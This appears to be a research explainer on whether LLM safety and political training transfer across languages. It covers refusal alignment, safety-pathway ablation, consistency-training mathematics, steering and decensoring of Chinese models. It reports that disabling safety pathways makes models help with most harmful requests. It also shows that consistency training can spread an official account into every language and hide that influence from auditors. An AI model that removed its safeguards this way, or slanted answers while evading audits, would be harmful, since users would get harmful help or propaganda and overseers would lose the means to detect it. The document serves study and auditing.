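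Suppose a model had two weights, and the gradient of its loss was (3, 4) on English refusals and (4, 0) on Chinese ones, so that the second weight affected only the English loss. A training step on the English refusals with a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the English loss by about 0.01 × (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 0.25 and the Chinese loss by about 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 0) = 0.12. A step on the Chinese refusals would lower the Chinese loss by about 0.16. If the Chinese gradient were (−4, 0), the English step would raise the Chinese loss by about 0.12.

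Real models probably have both weights that are shared across languages and weights that are specific to one language, since they use much the same refusal direction in many languages but differ more between languages in their last layers. A model can also learn more from the fine-tuning examples than the developer intends. An English refusal trains the model both to refuse and to write in English, and nothing in the example shows that these are separate behaviors.

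### Training in one language and testing in twelve

The most direct test is in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026). It started with two altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that had lost most of their tendency to refuse requests.

The researchers generated harmful requests in twelve European languages and paired each one with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then trained twelve copies of the small model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely than in the original model and the rejected one less likely. They trained each copy on 2,889 examples in one language and tested it on 1,400 new requests in each of the twelve languages. Some of the results are below, shown as the share of harmful requests that each copy helped with.

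| Training language | Tested in English | French | Polish | Czech | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 49.7% | 79.0% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| English | 0.9% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 19.6% |
| Czech | 10.5% | 6.5% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 18.8% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 12.3% | 33.0% | 23.9% | 8.1% |

Training in any of the twelve languages made the model safer in all the others, but not equally. English training worked well in Latvian, while Latvian training left the model helping with about a third of the harmful English requests. Ivanova found a similar one-way effect when removing refusal directions in English and Bashkir.

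In seven of the other eleven languages, the copy trained on English examples was safer than the copy trained on examples in the test language. The amount of text in each language in Llama's pretraining data is a more likely explanation than the quality of the examples. When a researcher checked 100 examples per language, 93 of the rejected English answers were actually dangerous, compared with 63 in both French and Latvian. Yet French was one of the best training languages and Latvian one of the worst, despite having the same count.

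Krasnodębska and colleagues also report better transfer between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Relatedness seems to matter less than the choice of training language, since training in English protected the model in Czech better than training in Polish did, even though Polish is closer to Czech. Latvian and Lithuanian are also related, but the copy trained in Latvian still helped with 18% of the Lithuanian requests.

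### A larger model gained less from English

The researchers also trained both sizes of Llama on mixtures of languages. The next table shows the average share of harmful requests the models helped with in the six less widely used languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training examples | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
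| Six widely used languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |

After English-only training, the large model still helped with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English examples alone are not enough. This holds for the large model, but the small one did better with English alone than with all twelve languages. The twelve-language mixture also contained twelve times as many examples, so some of the large model's improvement may come from the extra data.

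English-only training also made the small model less likely to answer in the user's language. After training, it answered only 23% of the Slovak requests in Slovak, 41% of the Czech ones in Czech and 45% of the German ones in German, down from between 74% and 88%. The large model answered in the user's language at least 99% of the time. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe, so the small model's low rates may partly reflect this switch in language rather than successful transfer.

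The copy of Llama that learned only from German refusals answered just 17% of German requests in German, but it answered English requests in English almost every time. Perhaps training restored the refusals that Llama had originally learned, which it could write most easily in English. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which had none of this training, also tended to refuse in English. It helped with only about 1% of the harmful requests, and it nearly always replied to requests in most languages with the same English sentence.

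Training hardly changed the models' scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge, but the small model got worse at everyday writing tasks in the less widely used languages. After English-only training, its average correctness score on those tasks fell from 2.05 to 1.14 out of 5. An unnecessary refusal or a reply in the wrong language would lower that score.

Both models had once been able to refuse, so the experiment may mostly have restored an old behaviour. A political policy that a model has never learned in any language might carry over less easily.

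### A model's English behaviour as the target

Writing good refusals in many languages is expensive. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoid the expense by using what a model already does in a strong language as the training target for weaker ones. With English as the strong language and Bengali as the weak one, the method works as follows:

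1. The researchers take a harmful request in English and its Bengali translation. They need no example answers in either language.
2. They run two copies of the model. The "student" receives only the Bengali request. The "teacher" receives both versions, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
3. One copy writes an answer. In the "on-policy" version of the method this is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
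4. For each token of that answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the possible next tokens. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays unchanged.

A token counts for more when the teacher's confidence is high and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a low probability. Before a final rescaling, the token's weight is the teacher's confidence multiplied by one minus that probability. If the teacher's confidence in "cannot" is 0.9 and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.99, the weight is only 0.009. Training therefore concentrates on the few words that turn an answer into a refusal.

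Qin and colleagues trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them in those languages and six others. The table gives failure rates for two of the models on 315 harmful requests per language, before and after on-policy training. An answer counts as a failure if it is harmful, incoherent or irrelevant.

| Test language | Used in training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
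|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 2.5% → 0.6% | 13.7% → 1.0% |
| Chinese | Yes | 10.8% → 1.0% | 6.3% → 0.3% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% → 2.2% | 22.2% → 3.8% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% → 1.3% | 13.3% → 2.2% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% → 5.1% | 19.7% → 16.8% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% → 4.1% | 94.9% → 67.6% |

The method worked in most of the languages not used in training, notably for Llama in Swahili. Qwen's failures in Swahili were mostly invalid answers. In the off-policy version, 57.1% of its Swahili answers were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but often couldn't write a sensible reply in Swahili. Training can therefore transfer the decision to refuse without giving the model the language skills to express it.

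The on-policy version reduced the models' general ability little, if at all. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%, and its mathematics score rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. When the researchers gave the teacher ready-made refusals instead of the English request and the instruction, Llama's knowledge score fell to 18.6%. Guessing among the test's four options would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to choose one, perhaps because it refused. Qwen3-8B did not show this drop. Neither test contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so good scores don't rule out a milder tendency to refuse too much.

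Qin and colleagues also tried Chinese as the strong language for Qwen3-8B, and the average failure rate on the same test was 11.8%, slightly worse than the 10.0% with English. The method trains the model to match its strong-language answers in other languages, whatever those answers are. A company that wanted the official account in every language could therefore use the model's Chinese answers as the target, and a company that wanted less slant could use its English ones. The tests covered harmful requests, though, and the method works only if the model already behaves as the developer wants in the strong language.

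### Training only what languages share

Miao and colleagues tried a more selective approach in August 2026. They looked for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, that contribute to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together or if changing one altered the other. They call the resulting chains safety pathways, and they call the links that appear in both English and another language shared pathways.

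To test whether the shared pathways matter, the researchers replaced their activity with its average on harmless requests. Qwen3-8B then helped with 91.7% of harmful requests in languages other than English, up from 32.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B with 52.7%, up from 31.4%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways changed almost nothing. Oddly, disabling all of Qwen's safety pathways, which include the shared ones, raised its rate less, to 82.7%.

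The researchers then trained only the weights linked to the English safety pathways, less than 1% of each model, on refusals in English and other languages. In a test with Google's Gemma 2, they left one of five languages out of the training at a time and tested the model in that language. The average share of harmful requests it helped with fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

In Gemma, English examples alone reduced the rate on a similar test from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding other languages reduced it to 2.3%. In Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 15.2% to 23.4% with English examples but fell to 8.3% with examples in several languages. However, Miao and colleagues elsewhere give Qwen's starting rate on this benchmark as 28.1%, so it isn't clear whether English training made the model worse. In both models, the rate was lowest with examples in several languages.

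This method raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 1.6% to 5.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Gemma's and Llama's rates fell slightly.

Wider research also supports training in several languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. They attribute this to uneven pretraining, a shortage of preference data from native speakers and internal safety signals that carry over poorly. They also cite a study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, which found that fine-tuning on new languages weakened a model's safeguards even when the data were harmless. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model for Uyghur or Tibetan speakers would therefore need to check its behaviour in the languages it already supported as well.

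### From harmful requests to political answers

Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests in every language, but on political questions they usually want it to give a particular account of events. A refusal needs only a few stock words, while an account of the Xinjiang camps needs facts, names and a choice between loaded terms, which the model has learned from different texts in each language. Fine-tuning on an English example can teach the model what to say about the camps without making the corresponding Chinese wording more likely.

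Deflection may also transfer badly. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which Zhang and colleagues trained models to imitate another model's refusals. When the training data included ambiguous refusals, attacks on the trained models succeeded more often, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Chinese models often hedge their political answers in Chinese, so those answers would be poor training examples.

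The review also finds that translated safety tests miss harms specific to a culture, and translated political tests could similarly miss criticism. In TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, Geoffrey Rockwell of the University of Alberta said that native speakers may criticise the Chinese government in less direct ways that AI translations don't capture.

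Political opinions can carry over very well between languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) measured whether models agreed with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Six models gave reasonably stable answers, and their opinions were nearly the same in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The few differences included somewhat stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

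That similarity could have been a coincidence, so the researchers used DPO to push two models to the left or the right, with examples only from English party manifestos. The answers shifted almost equally in all five languages, whereas only the English answers should have shifted if the models' political leanings were separate in each language.

This is the best evidence that political training transfers across languages, but the conditions favoured transfer. The five languages are closely connected, the models mostly had to agree or disagree, and their opinions were already similar in all five before training. On China, by contrast, models start from different positions in Chinese and English.

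Even perfect transfer would not remove that difference. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds of the official account by 6 in both languages left a wide gap between Chinese and English. Dividing them by 28 in both would cut the rates from 60% and 10% to about 5% and 0.4%, making the model fairly consistent. English-only training is therefore more promising for a developer who wants to remove the official account than for one who wants to spread it.

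### Chinese models before and after retraining

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that SpeechMap tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in May 2025 and found the most thorough censorship in Chinese. The models also censored their English answers and, less consistently, some of their Finnish ones. This looks like partial transfer of the developer's political training across languages, although censored text in the pretraining data could produce some of the same pattern.

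Other companies have since retrained Chinese models to remove the censorship, which lets researchers look for transfer in the opposite direction. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, the company describes the answers as unbiased and accurate, and says that it tested the model itself on more than 1,000 examples in several languages.

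An outside test of R1 1776 gave a less favourable result. xlr8harder, the developer of SpeechMap, gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, and R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese, TechCrunch reported in March 2025. xlr8harder said this was probably a "generalization failure", made worse by the censored Chinese text in the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations.

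The result shows that the retraining was incomplete in Chinese. To tell whether it had any effect there, we would need the original R1's refusals of the same requests for comparison. The result also isn't a clean test of English-only training, because some of the retraining examples may have been in Chinese. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity as saying that it used a multilingual tool to detect censorship while preparing the retraining.

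In October 2026, two vendors released modified Qwen models and reported much larger changes. Interpretic AI used the Chinese versions of Pan and Xu's 145 questions and counted 113 of them as politically sensitive. It reports that the original Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to 98 of those 113 questions (86.7%), and the modified version only 4 (3.5%). Hirundo reports a fall from 46.6% to 4.0% for Qwen3-Coder on its own test, which counts bias and propaganda as well as censorship.

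Both vendors publish the models they measured, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication as of 1 November. Interpretic AI also warns that a substantive answer may not be correct, so a model with a lower censorship rate could still give slanted or invented accounts.

Neither result shows whether a change in one language appeared in another. Interpretic AI asked its political questions only in Chinese, and Hirundo's overall score doesn't separate languages. Pan and Xu's questions also exist in English, so anyone with both versions of Qwen3.8-27B could ask them in the two languages and see whether the English answers changed too.

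## Training a model to give the same answer in every language

Qin and colleagues' self-distillation treats one language as the teacher, so the developer decides in advance which language's answers the others should match. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that lets two languages influence each other. It defines consistency mathematically and presents a way to train for it.

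### Consistency as a round trip

A model can answer an English question directly, or a translator can translate the question into Chinese, let the model answer in Chinese, and translate the answer back into English. Roughly, the model is consistent if both methods give the same answers with the same probabilities, and if the same holds for questions first asked in Chinese.

Let x₁ be a prompt and y₁ an answer in language 1, and let x₂ and y₂ be a prompt and an answer in language 2. The probability that the model gives answer y₁ to prompt x₁ is π(y₁ | x₁). A sentence can have several translations, so the translators are probabilities too: τ₁₂(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that x₁ becomes x₂, and τ₂₁ works in the other direction. The round trip produces answer y₁ with probability

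R₁(y₁ | x₁) = Σ τ₁₂(x₂ | x₁) · π(y₂ | x₂) · τ₂₁(y₁ | y₂),

where Σ means adding up the results for every possible x₂ and y₂. The model is consistent for x₁ if

D( π(· | x₁) ‖ R₁(· | x₁)^T₁ ) ≤ ε.

The dots stand for all possible answers. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities p and q is Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). The tolerance ε sets how much difference is acceptable. Each round-trip probability is raised to a positive power T₁, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. An exponent above 1 makes the most likely answers even more likely, and one below 1 makes the probabilities more even. A matching condition with its own exponent, T₂, covers prompts in language 2.

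The exponents are there because a model can favour the same answer in two languages with very different confidence. Google's Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", but only 0.13 in German. Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute such differences partly to vocabulary and how models split text into tokens.

This makes the definition very lenient for political answers. If an event has only two possible accounts, a model that gives the official one 55% of the time in English and 95% of the time in Chinese can count as perfectly consistent, because some exponent turns one set of probabilities into the other. An auditor who cares how often users get each account should set both exponents to 1.

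### The training objective and its optimum

The training method, penalized consistency optimization (PCO), starts from an existing model, ρ, called the reference. For each prompt in language 1, it trains a new model π to make this quantity as small as possible:

KL( π(· | x₁) ‖ ρ(· | x₁) ) − β₁ · E[ log R₁(y₁ | x₁) ]

The first term is a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the reference model. E is an average over the new model's answers, so the second term rewards answers that are also likely by way of the other language. R₁ uses the reference model's answers, which keeps the target fixed during training. The positive weight β₁ sets how much agreement counts in language 1, and β₂ does the same for language 2. The full objective adds the averages for the two languages.

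The two terms combine into a single KL divergence plus a constant, which gives an exact formula for the best possible model, π⋆:

π⋆(y₁ | x₁) = ρ(y₁ | x₁) · R₁(y₁ | x₁)^β₁ / Z₁

Z₁ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula takes the probability of an answer through language 2, raises it to the power β₁, and multiplies the result by the answer's probability in language 1. So an answer that is nearly impossible in either language tends to disappear from both. The model's answers in a language barely change when that language's weight β is near zero, and follow the other language's answers more closely as β grows. If translation is perfect and β₁ × β₂ = 1, the best model meets the definition exactly, with ε = 0.

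### Two accounts and three choices of weights

Suppose a model answers a question about a disputed event, perfectly translated between English and Chinese, with either account A or the official line, B. It gives A with probability 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Chinese, and otherwise gives B.

With both weights at 1, the product for A is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the product for B is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives A a probability of about 0.69 and B about 0.31. The Chinese calculation multiplies the same numbers, so it gives the same result.

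With a weight of 2 for English, the products in English become 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 for A and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for B, so A's probability falls to 0.36. With a weight of 1/2 for Chinese, the products in Chinese are 0.2 × √0.9 ≈ 0.19 for A and 0.8 × √0.1 ≈ 0.25 for B, so A's probability is 0.43.

| Weight for English | Weight for Chinese | Account A in English | Account A in Chinese | Likelier account |
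|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 0.90 | 0.20 | A in English, B in Chinese |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | A in both |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.36 | 0.43 | B in both |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | A in both |

The method makes the model tend to give the same account in both languages, but which account it gives depends on the weights and the starting model. A company that must follow the official line and a company that wants to avoid it could both use the same software, with the weights swapped.

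Equal weights also favor the language in which the model gives its top answer a higher probability. Account A wins in the second row because the odds were 9 to 1 for A in English but only 4 to 1 for B in Chinese. If post-training had made the Chinese answers more rigid, raising the probability of B to 0.97, the probability of A would be only 0.22 in both languages.

Unequal weights can also make a language give an answer more often than the language it is following does. In the last row, Chinese gives A more often than English ever did. Liu, Qi and colleagues use weights as far apart as 10 and 0.1 in some experiments. In this example, a weight of 10 for English and 0.1 for Chinese would in theory make the English answers follow the official line more than 99.9% of the time, although the Chinese answers followed it only 80% of the time at the start.

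A model with the same probabilities in both languages can still give different answers, because it draws each answer at random. If A has a probability of 0.69 in both languages, an English and a Chinese user would get the same account about 57% of the time, up from 26% before training. A developer who wants the same answer every time also has to make the model nearly certain of one answer, or have it always give its most likely answer.

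### A cheaper version of the training

PCO is slow because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) avoids this by using the formula for the best model as a target. Let z(y₁ | x₁) be the score from which the model calculates the probability of an answer. DCO adjusts the model to reduce the absolute difference

| z(y₁ | x₁) − log ρ(y₁ | x₁) − β₁ log R₁(y₁ | x₁) |,

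added up over the answers, and does the same in language 2. In theory it arrives at the same model as PCO. With perfect translation, R₁ is simply the reference model's probability of giving the translated answer to the translated question, which is quick to calculate.

DCO needs questions and candidate answers in both languages, but nobody has to mark which answers are correct. This is convenient when people disagree about the truth, but it also means the training does not favour true answers over false ones.

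The choice of candidate answers also matters. If a developer trains on two written accounts of 4 June but leaves out refusals and deflections, the training does not directly make the model refuse or deflect more consistently across languages.

### Results on factual questions

Liu, Qi and colleagues tested DCO on nine open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions that together cover 26 languages. One set, MMMLU, consists of general-knowledge questions with four options. The consistency score, RankC, measures how similarly a model ranks the options in two languages, with the most weight on the top choice. Identical rankings score 100, and random rankings of four options would average about 38.

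The table shows three models before and after joint training in twelve languages.

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 → 79.2 | 72.5% → 76.5% | 58.1% → 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 70.3 | 57.3% → 64.8% | 45.8% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 → 78.8 | 76.6% → 77.0% | 67.3% → 68.6% |

In tests that paired English with one other language at a time, consistency on MMMLU rose for all nine models in all eleven languages. Chinese had both the smallest gain, 3 points for Qwen3-8B, and the largest, 19 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

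DCO did better than CALM, an earlier method that trains a model on the answer it gives in most languages. On Qwen2.5-14B, DCO raised consistency by 10.6 points, while CALM raised it by 4.2 and left English accuracy unchanged. Preference training on the correct answers raised consistency slightly more than DCO, by 12.3 points. Following that training with DCO gave the highest consistency in four of the five models compared. A developer could similarly train a model on a political line and then make it consistent across languages, but the developer's chosen answers would take the place of the correct ones.

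Accuracy rose even though the training contained no correct answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues explain that models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so multiplying the probabilities favours the answer from the language in which the model is more confident, and usually more accurate. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.41 for questions it answered correctly and 0.98 for those it got wrong. Confidence is a poorer guide to which political answers are accurate, because a developer can train a model to give an official account with high confidence.

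An experiment with English and Swahili shows how consistency and accuracy can come apart.

| Language that mostly keeps its answers | Consistency (49.4 before training) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (equal weights) | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| English | 56.6 | Slight rise | +4.2 points |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |

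The model was most consistent when it followed its much weaker Swahili answers, but this also damaged its English the most. An auditor who looked only at the consistency score would therefore pick the worst of the three models. A model that ranked option A first and D last on every question, in every language, would even score 100 on RankC.

After DCO on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B also became about 11 points more consistent on other subjects, such as anatomy and college mathematics. Training on harmless facts might therefore change political answers too, in a direction that depends on the weights, but the experiment did not test this.

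In nearly all these tests, the model chooses among listed answers. In a small trial of PCO in English and Chinese, two models wrote out their reasoning before answering MMMLU questions, though each question still had one correct answer. The overlap between the questions a model got right in each language rose from 68.9% to 72.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70.9% to 71.8% for Gemma 3 12B.

### Translating every question first

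A service could instead translate each question into one language, have the model answer in that language, and translate the answer back. This needs no retraining, and if the language is English, how the model tends to answer in Chinese becomes largely irrelevant. It could also simplify filtering, because the service could check every conversation against one word list.

The main drawbacks of translating every question into English are the time and money it takes. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* that this wastes computation when the model can reason reliably from the original. They therefore trained two Qwen3 models to call a translator only when translation was likely to improve the answer. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy by 8.4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gains were especially large in languages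 with little training text.

That version is unlikely to make a model's political answers match across languages. The trained models often called the translator for Yoruba and Zulu but rarely for Chinese, because they could already solve Chinese questions without it. A model that gives the official account in Chinese can usually interpret the question correctly too, so it would probably not call the translator.

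Translation also introduces errors. *SoT* (2025), a study of multilingual reasoning, found that these errors carry over into later steps and lower performance. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) notes that experiments with ready-made translations leave out both the expense and the errors of a real translation service.

Even a competent translation may change the meaning of a political question. Pan and Xu's prompt about the famine of 1959 to 1961, for example, uses a Chinese euphemism. A translator has to choose between a literal version, which an English-trained model may not recognise, and a familiar name that implies a judgment the user didn't express.

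Translation can also remove clues about where the user lives. In *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, leaving out explicit hints about the place. To suggest flowers for a festival in late August, for example, a model has to infer from a question in Chinese that the user means a Chinese festival, and an English translation would remove that clue. Even with the original wording, the best model answered only 44.5% of the questions correctly. *No One Fits All* (2026) cites several studies in which translation failed on questions that depend on local culture.

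### Steering the model while it answers

Steering changes a model's hidden states while the model generates text, without changing its weights. It adds very little computation, but the developer has to find a direction that works and decide where and how strongly to apply it.

In July 2026, Manev tried to steer Gemma 3 12B to answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian (*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*). Many of the questions had more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. Manev compared steering with a prompt telling the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture, and with a small set of extra weights trained on the preferred answers.

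All three methods usually moved the English answers in the intended direction, but only part of the way. The next table shows one set of results, measured as the distance between the model's answers in the two languages. A distance of 0 means the model gives each answer equally often in both.

| Target language | No change | Perspective prompt | Steering | Extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
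| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

Steering harmed answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction much more than the prompt or the extra weights did. In one test on such facts, the Bulgarian version made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, and the Spanish version made them worse for 234 and better for 58. Steering also took a lot of tuning, since Manev searched 15 strengths at each of 48 layers, or 720 combinations for each version.

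The prompt worked best overall, but it also had the broadest effect. On a separate set of questions about everyday culture, the share of answers that fitted the target country rose from 32.7% to 86.0% with the prompt and hardly changed with the other two methods. This breadth could be a problem for political questions, because Ozerov found that telling some models they were running in mainland China made them more favourable to Beijing. A prompt that asks for a Chinese perspective on food or holidays might therefore also lead a model to give the official line on politics.

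Manev moved English answers towards those in other languages and did not test Chinese. It remains unclear how well any of these methods would move a model's Chinese answers towards its English ones, or how much they would change its political answers.

### The nearest test on political questions

No published study seems to have tested PCO or DCO on open political questions. One obstacle is deciding when two answers agree. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes another training method that rewards agreement, but the method assumes answers have a common form, such as a number. Two essays about the Xinjiang camps have no such form, so a person or a judge model would have to decide whether they agree.

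The closest trial, *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026), uses steering. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with statements from the Political Compass, a test that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They rotated each language's hidden states to line up with the English ones, then calculated one direction from politically slanted answers to neutral ones and applied it in every language.

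The steering was stronger when the model was more confident. Its strength was a chosen maximum multiplied by (1 − *u*), where *u* measures the model's uncertainty from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely).

Nadeem and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. They report that differences in stance between languages fell sharply and that most languages ended up close to neutral. Using one shared direction gave more consistent results than calculating a separate direction for each language, particularly in Asian languages with little training text.

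This is encouraging for a developer who wants even-handed answers, but the test is narrow. The models gave a stance and a two-sentence justification on general economic and social issues, but did not describe disputed events. Two answers can be equally close to the political centre and still make different factual claims. The quality scores covered length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so they would not have detected false statements. Nadeem and colleagues also warn that using English as the reference may carry English-language bias into the other languages.

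The amount of inconsistency that training should remove is uncertain. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) asked models to answer as people with particular ideologies in 14 languages. Changing the language often shifted their positions by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass, but models playing a left-libertarian usually stayed closer to that position than to the opposite one. Translation differences may cause some of these shifts. Training a model to give the same answer to poorly matched translations could teach it to ignore real differences between questions.

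### Whether every language should get the same answer

A person who can read only Chinese has as much reason to want an accurate account of 4 June as someone who reads English. If a model's answers differ between languages, people who know several languages can compare them, while everyone else has to rely on the version they get. Consistency also makes audits more useful. If a model reliably gives the same answers in 50 languages, an auditor can test it thoroughly in a few and check samples in the rest.

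Some answers should differ between languages. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example that a model asked "What is the emergency number?" should not answer 911 everywhere. They applied four existing methods for making a model handle languages more alike to Gemma 3 12B and tested it in six languages besides English. On average, every method improved answers to general-knowledge questions and worsened answers to questions about local life. One of the strongest methods gained 1.9 percentage points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on local questions. The trained models also chose answers typical of Britain or the United States more often.

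Han and colleagues recovered part of the loss by steering the models towards shared knowledge in one layer and local knowledge in a later one, though some of the loss remained in the most strongly aligned models. DCO was not among the four methods, so its effect on local answers is unknown, but Liu, Qi and colleagues also warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures.

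This is a good reason to leave questions about local life out of consistency training, but a weaker reason to accept different accounts of a historical event. Language is also only a rough guide to location. Han and colleagues counted Spain's answers as correct for questions in Spanish, which would be wrong for many users in Mexico. Language doesn't determine which law applies either, since China's rules cover services offered in mainland China, not everyone who writes in Chinese. When an answer depends on the country, as with laws and emergency numbers, a service can ask for the user's location or put it in the system prompt, and keep the facts the same in every language.

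A stronger objection is that training a model for consistency can spread one wrong answer to every language. It also removes disagreement between languages, which is sometimes the only visible sign of an error. The Swahili experiment shows that this can happen with ordinary facts. In politics, the wrong answer could come from a government that controls most of the text in one language.

Waight and colleagues describe the gap between languages, which a company could hide through translation or fine-tuning, as "just a visible symptom" of state media's influence on the training data. Their audits of commercial models depend on comparing answers across languages, so a company that closed the gap would also make the influence harder to detect.

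In the two-account example, equal weights close the gap completely, but they also raise the share of English answers that give the official line from 10% to 31%. An auditor using parallel prompts would find no difference between the languages. To notice the change, the auditor would have to compare the model with its earlier version or check its answers against independent evidence.
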